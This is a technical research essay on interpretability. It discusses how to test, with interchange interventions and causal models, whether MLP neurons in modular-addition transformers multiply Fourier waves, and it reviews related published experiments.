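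Models also differ in their MLPs. GPT-J and Pythia have GELU neurons of the kind discussed here, but Llama's neurons are gated. Each one computes two weighted sums, g and u, and outputs SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU, like GELU, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Near zero, SiLU(g) ≈ g/2 + g²/4. If g includes cos(wa) and u includes cos(wb), the linear part of SiLU is enough to produce ½cos(wa)cos(wb). A gated neuron can therefore multiply two waves directly, without relying on the even part of its activation.

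## Stating the multiplication step as a testable causal model

Researchers can test an explanation of a network by turning it into a causal model, which predicts how the output will change when they change an internal value while the network runs.

### What a causal model has to specify

The procedure comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). A researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables, matches each variable to a part of the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network respond alike to the same interventions. The paper contrasts this with probing, which only tests whether a value can be predicted from a network's activity, and so can succeed on a value that plays no part in the output.

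The standard intervention is the interchange, which takes a base input and a source input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines its result as the output for the base input when a chosen variable is set to the value it would have for the source input. Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by computing S = a + b and then S + c. If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6, copying S from the source gives 9 + 3 = 12. A network that works this way should also output 12 when a researcher copies the activations that correspond to S.

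The part of the network matched to a variable in the causal model doesn't have to be a single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find suitable directions across many neurons while the network's weights stay fixed. In modular addition, the directions can be read from the weights, so no search is needed.

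The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of interchanges in which the algorithm and the network give the same output. However, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. For the multiplication step, this choice largely determines whether a high score is meaningful.

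### Three candidate models

The table gives three models of what the MLP computes at each key frequency. Each model then weights its variables by cos(wc) and sin(wc), sums the results over the frequencies, and outputs the candidate c with the highest score.

| Model | Variables at each frequency | Effect of copying them all from a pair with the same a + b but a different a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Four-product | cos(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb), cos(wa)sin(wb) | The variables change, but the logits do not |
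| Two-wave | cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b)) | Nothing changes |
| Scaled-wave | The same two waves, each multiplied by \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| | The logits grow or shrink |

The scaled waves produce pizza logits. In the network, the two-wave and scaled-wave models correspond to the two directions that the neuron-logit map reads at each frequency. The four-product model needs four directions per frequency, one for each product.

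If a researcher copies every variable at every frequency from the source, all three models predict the source's answer. To tell the models apart, the researcher must intervene on only some of the variables or compare the sizes of the logits.

### Why four products are too many

In many of these networks, an experimenter cannot set two of the variables in the four-product model, sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb), separately. If a network treats a and b alike, each neuron gives the same output for (a, b) as for (b, a), and so does any weighted sum of neurons. Swapping the inputs turns one of these products into the other, so any direction that contains one must contain an equal amount of the other.

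For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, the products sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb) are about −0.097 and 0.878. For 5 + 3, the two values swap, but every neuron's output stays the same. Only their sum, sin(w(a+b)) ≈ 0.782, is available to the rest of the network.

The other two products, cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb), are unchanged by the swap, so they can have separate directions. The readout uses only their difference, which is cos(w(a+b)). Their sum is cos(w(a−b)), which the network has to cancel. A network of this kind therefore has at most three separate quantities at each frequency, and two of them affect the answer.

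Trainable attention preserves the symmetry as long as it does not depend on position, because swapping a and b swaps both their weights and their values. The mainline model's learned position vectors could break the symmetry, but the coefficients that Nanda and colleagues published suggest that these vectors hardly do. In all five sine readings, the coefficients of sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb) match to every printed digit. At frequency 42, for example, both are 67.8. Symmetry does not require the two coefficients in a cosine reading to match, and at most frequencies they differ slightly.

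The argument fails for networks with separate input weights for a and b, because a cluster of neurons in such a network can contain all four products independently. Some of the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied are of this kind. The readout still uses only two combinations of the four products, so the two-wave model makes the same predictions about the answer with half as many variables.

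### Why copying the readings is a weak test

Copying the mainline model's activity along all ten of its readout directions from one run to another would not distinguish multiplication from memorisation. The copy would almost certainly transfer the source run's answer, because the 2023 ablations showed that the logits depend almost entirely on activity along those directions. The same would happen in a network that had memorised all 12,769 answers but used the same readout.

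Copying a single frequency tests slightly more, because the other frequencies still support the answer for the base input. But the readout is linear, so its weights already determine how the copied and original readings combine. The experiment would confirm that arithmetic without testing where the readings came from.

Recent checks have the same limitation. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* keeps only the average and the five strongest frequencies in a + b (or a − b for subtraction) in the neurons' outputs. Mean accuracy stays between 0.941 and 1.000 across its conditions, and removing those frequencies instead lowers accuracy by 0.987 to 0.996. This is good evidence that the networks use these frequencies, but both interventions come after the ReLU. *Grokking Can Be Steered* works even later in the network, fitting a trigonometric function to the logits using only the training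 pairs. The function classifies every unseen pair correctly.

### Changing a wave before the ReLU

A test of the multiplication has to alter what the neurons receive and let them compute the result. The simplest place to do this is a constant-attention network, where each pre-activation is a part that depends on a plus a part that depends on b:

1. From the weights, find how strongly each neuron receives cos(wa) and sin(wa) at one key frequency.
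2. Run the network on a pair, and replace a's wave at angle wa with one at angle wa + θ. Leave b's wave alone.
3. Apply the ReLU and the output weights as usual.
4. Compare the two readings at that frequency with the prediction, for many values of θ and b.

The two readings are the coordinates of a point. Both the two-wave and the scaled-wave model predict that the point rotates by θ around the origin. Its distance from the origin stays the same in the two-wave model, but is proportional to |cos((w(a−b)+θ)/2)| in the scaled-wave model. An MLP that only added a function of a to a function of b would fail this test, because changing a's wave would move the point by the same amount in the same direction for every b.

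θ does not have to correspond to a whole number. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes interchange interventions as setting only values that actually arise in the model, so an in-between angle is a broader kind of intervention. It is useful because no fit to the real input pairs has used these angles.

There is a precedent in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found a circle of weekdays inside Mistral 7B. They moved the model's internal state to points across the circle, at 21 radii and 100 angles, and recorded which weekday the model then favoured in answer to questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They concluded that the angle encodes the starting day.

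However, angles between those of real inputs may not represent anything in a model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's early-layer state around a similar circle for weekdays at constant speed. The output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays, so they interpret the circle as seven separate states. This is less of a concern for modular addition, where real inputs are closer together. Neighbouring weekdays are about 51 degrees apart, but for p = 113 the angles of real inputs at each frequency are only 3.2 degrees apart, so any angle is within 1.6 degrees of a real one. Changing the angle at one frequency but not the others is a bigger departure from real inputs, since no number produces that combination of waves.

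With ReLU neurons and independent phases, doubling the size of a's wave leaves the product's angle unchanged but raises the product coefficient by only 14%, from 0.540 to 0.616. True multiplication would also leave the angle unchanged, but it would double the product.

When the phases are equal, making one wave stronger also changes the angle of the readings. The neurons receive the vector sum of the two points on the circle, and the readings point at twice that sum's angle. If a is at 0 degrees and b at 90, the sum is at 45 degrees and the readings are at 90, which is correct. Doubling a's wave moves the sum to 26.6 degrees and the readings to 53.1, which corresponds to a different answer at this frequency. All three candidate models therefore hold only while the two waves are equally strong, and a fair test has to keep them equal.

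### An example with a and b on opposite sides of the circle

The two-wave and scaled-wave models differ most when w(a−b) is close to π. For example, when p = 59, the pairs 20 + 20 and 35 + 5 both have the answer 40. At frequency k = 1, the score for 40 in the two-wave model is 1 for both pairs. In the scaled-wave model, the score is 1 for 20 + 20 but only 0.027 for 35 + 5, because the angle between 35 and 5 is 183 degrees.

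Swapping the readings of these two pairs would show which model describes the output better, but would not test how the neurons produced it. To test that, we can start with 20 + 20 and, before the ReLU, shift a's wave forward by 90 degrees and b's wave back by 90 degrees. This corresponds to the inputs 34.75 and 5.25. Their sum is still 40, but their waves are now exactly half a cycle apart, which is impossible for whole-number inputs when p is odd.

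| Prediction | Score of 40 before turning | Score of 40 after turning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-wave model | 1 | 1 |
| Scaled-wave model | 1 | 0 |
| Scaled waves with a secondary wave, also turned | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Scaled waves with a secondary wave, left alone | 0.63 | −0.37 |

The last two rows include the secondary wave that Yip and colleagues found, with the same correction as before, 0.37 times the pizza term. This wave has twice the main frequency, so it must turn 180 degrees when the main wave turns 90. A researcher who forgot this would see the score change sign and might wrongly reject a correct account of the main wave.

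For some networks, we can tell which model fails from the weights alone, without an experiment. If every neuron has equal phases and receives only plain waves at this frequency, the turned waves cancel exactly. The neurons then receive no input, so the two-wave model must fail. If the phases are independent and well spread, the score barely changes and the scaled-wave model fails.

The result is harder to predict for the mainline model, where attention may supply some of the products. Shifting the phases of the waves in the embedding would also change those products, but shifting them after attention would not. Comparing the results of the two interventions would help measure attention's share of the multiplication.

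### The closest published tests

A literature search found no published interchange test of this step in a modular addition network. It also found no test by path patching, which copies a value along a single connection, or by causal scrubbing, which swaps in activity from inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. McCracken and colleagues came close by replacing pre-activations with fitted waves, but each replacement approximated the original values for the same input, so they didn't test what happens when a wave changes.

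*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* also intervenes before the MLP. Its networks learn addition in two "languages" with separate number tokens. The intervention averages the activity for each answer in one language, finds the eight main directions in which these averages vary, and removes those directions while the network adds in the other language. In networks trained only on addition, this cuts accuracy by 0.928.

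That result could occur even if no sum exists before the MLP, because the eight directions may carry the inputs themselves. Plain waves in a and b cancel when averaged over all 113 pairs with the same answer, but the averages use only the training pairs, about 34 per answer, so some of each input wave is left over. If the directions do carry the inputs, removing them would break the network no matter where it multiplies.

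*From Groups to Rings* (Zheng, Li and colleagues) reports interchange accuracies of at least 0.97 for transformers trained on 11 commutative algebras, which are number systems with their own rules for adding and multiplying. The interchanged variables are the independent components into which each algebra splits. The high accuracy shows that the networks keep these components separate, but not how a network multiplies two waves within one of them.

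In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) changed what ReLU neurons receive in 128 networks that compose permutations of five objects. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy from 99.99% to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Multiplication would produce the same pattern, since (−u)v = −uv and (−u)(−v) = uv. But Stander and colleagues attribute the result to neurons that detect when the two contributions cancel, so sign flips alone can't establish that the neurons multiply.

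They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. They treat this as evidence against a rival account in which the networks multiply matrices. But the absolute value also works in modular addition, as the product account predicts.

The closest interchange test was run on a language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applied distributed alignment search to Llama-3.1-8B as it answered questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Just before the MLP in layer 18, either input could be swapped with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the input month fell by about 80 points, and directions encoding the answer appeared. This indicates that the model combines the two inputs largely in that MLP.

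Feucht and colleagues traced most of that MLP's contribution to 28 neurons. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. On the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 read one input through the gate and the other through the second weighted sum. This arrangement lets a gated neuron multiply two waves directly.

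The waves have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. It therefore doesn't do the addition on its circle of months. This is a reason for caution in interpreting the Mistral experiment, because moving a point on a circle can change the answer even if the model adds by other means. The layer-18 swaps don't establish the formula either. Every copied value came from a real question, so any MLP that combined the two inputs correctly would pass, whether or not it multiplied waves.
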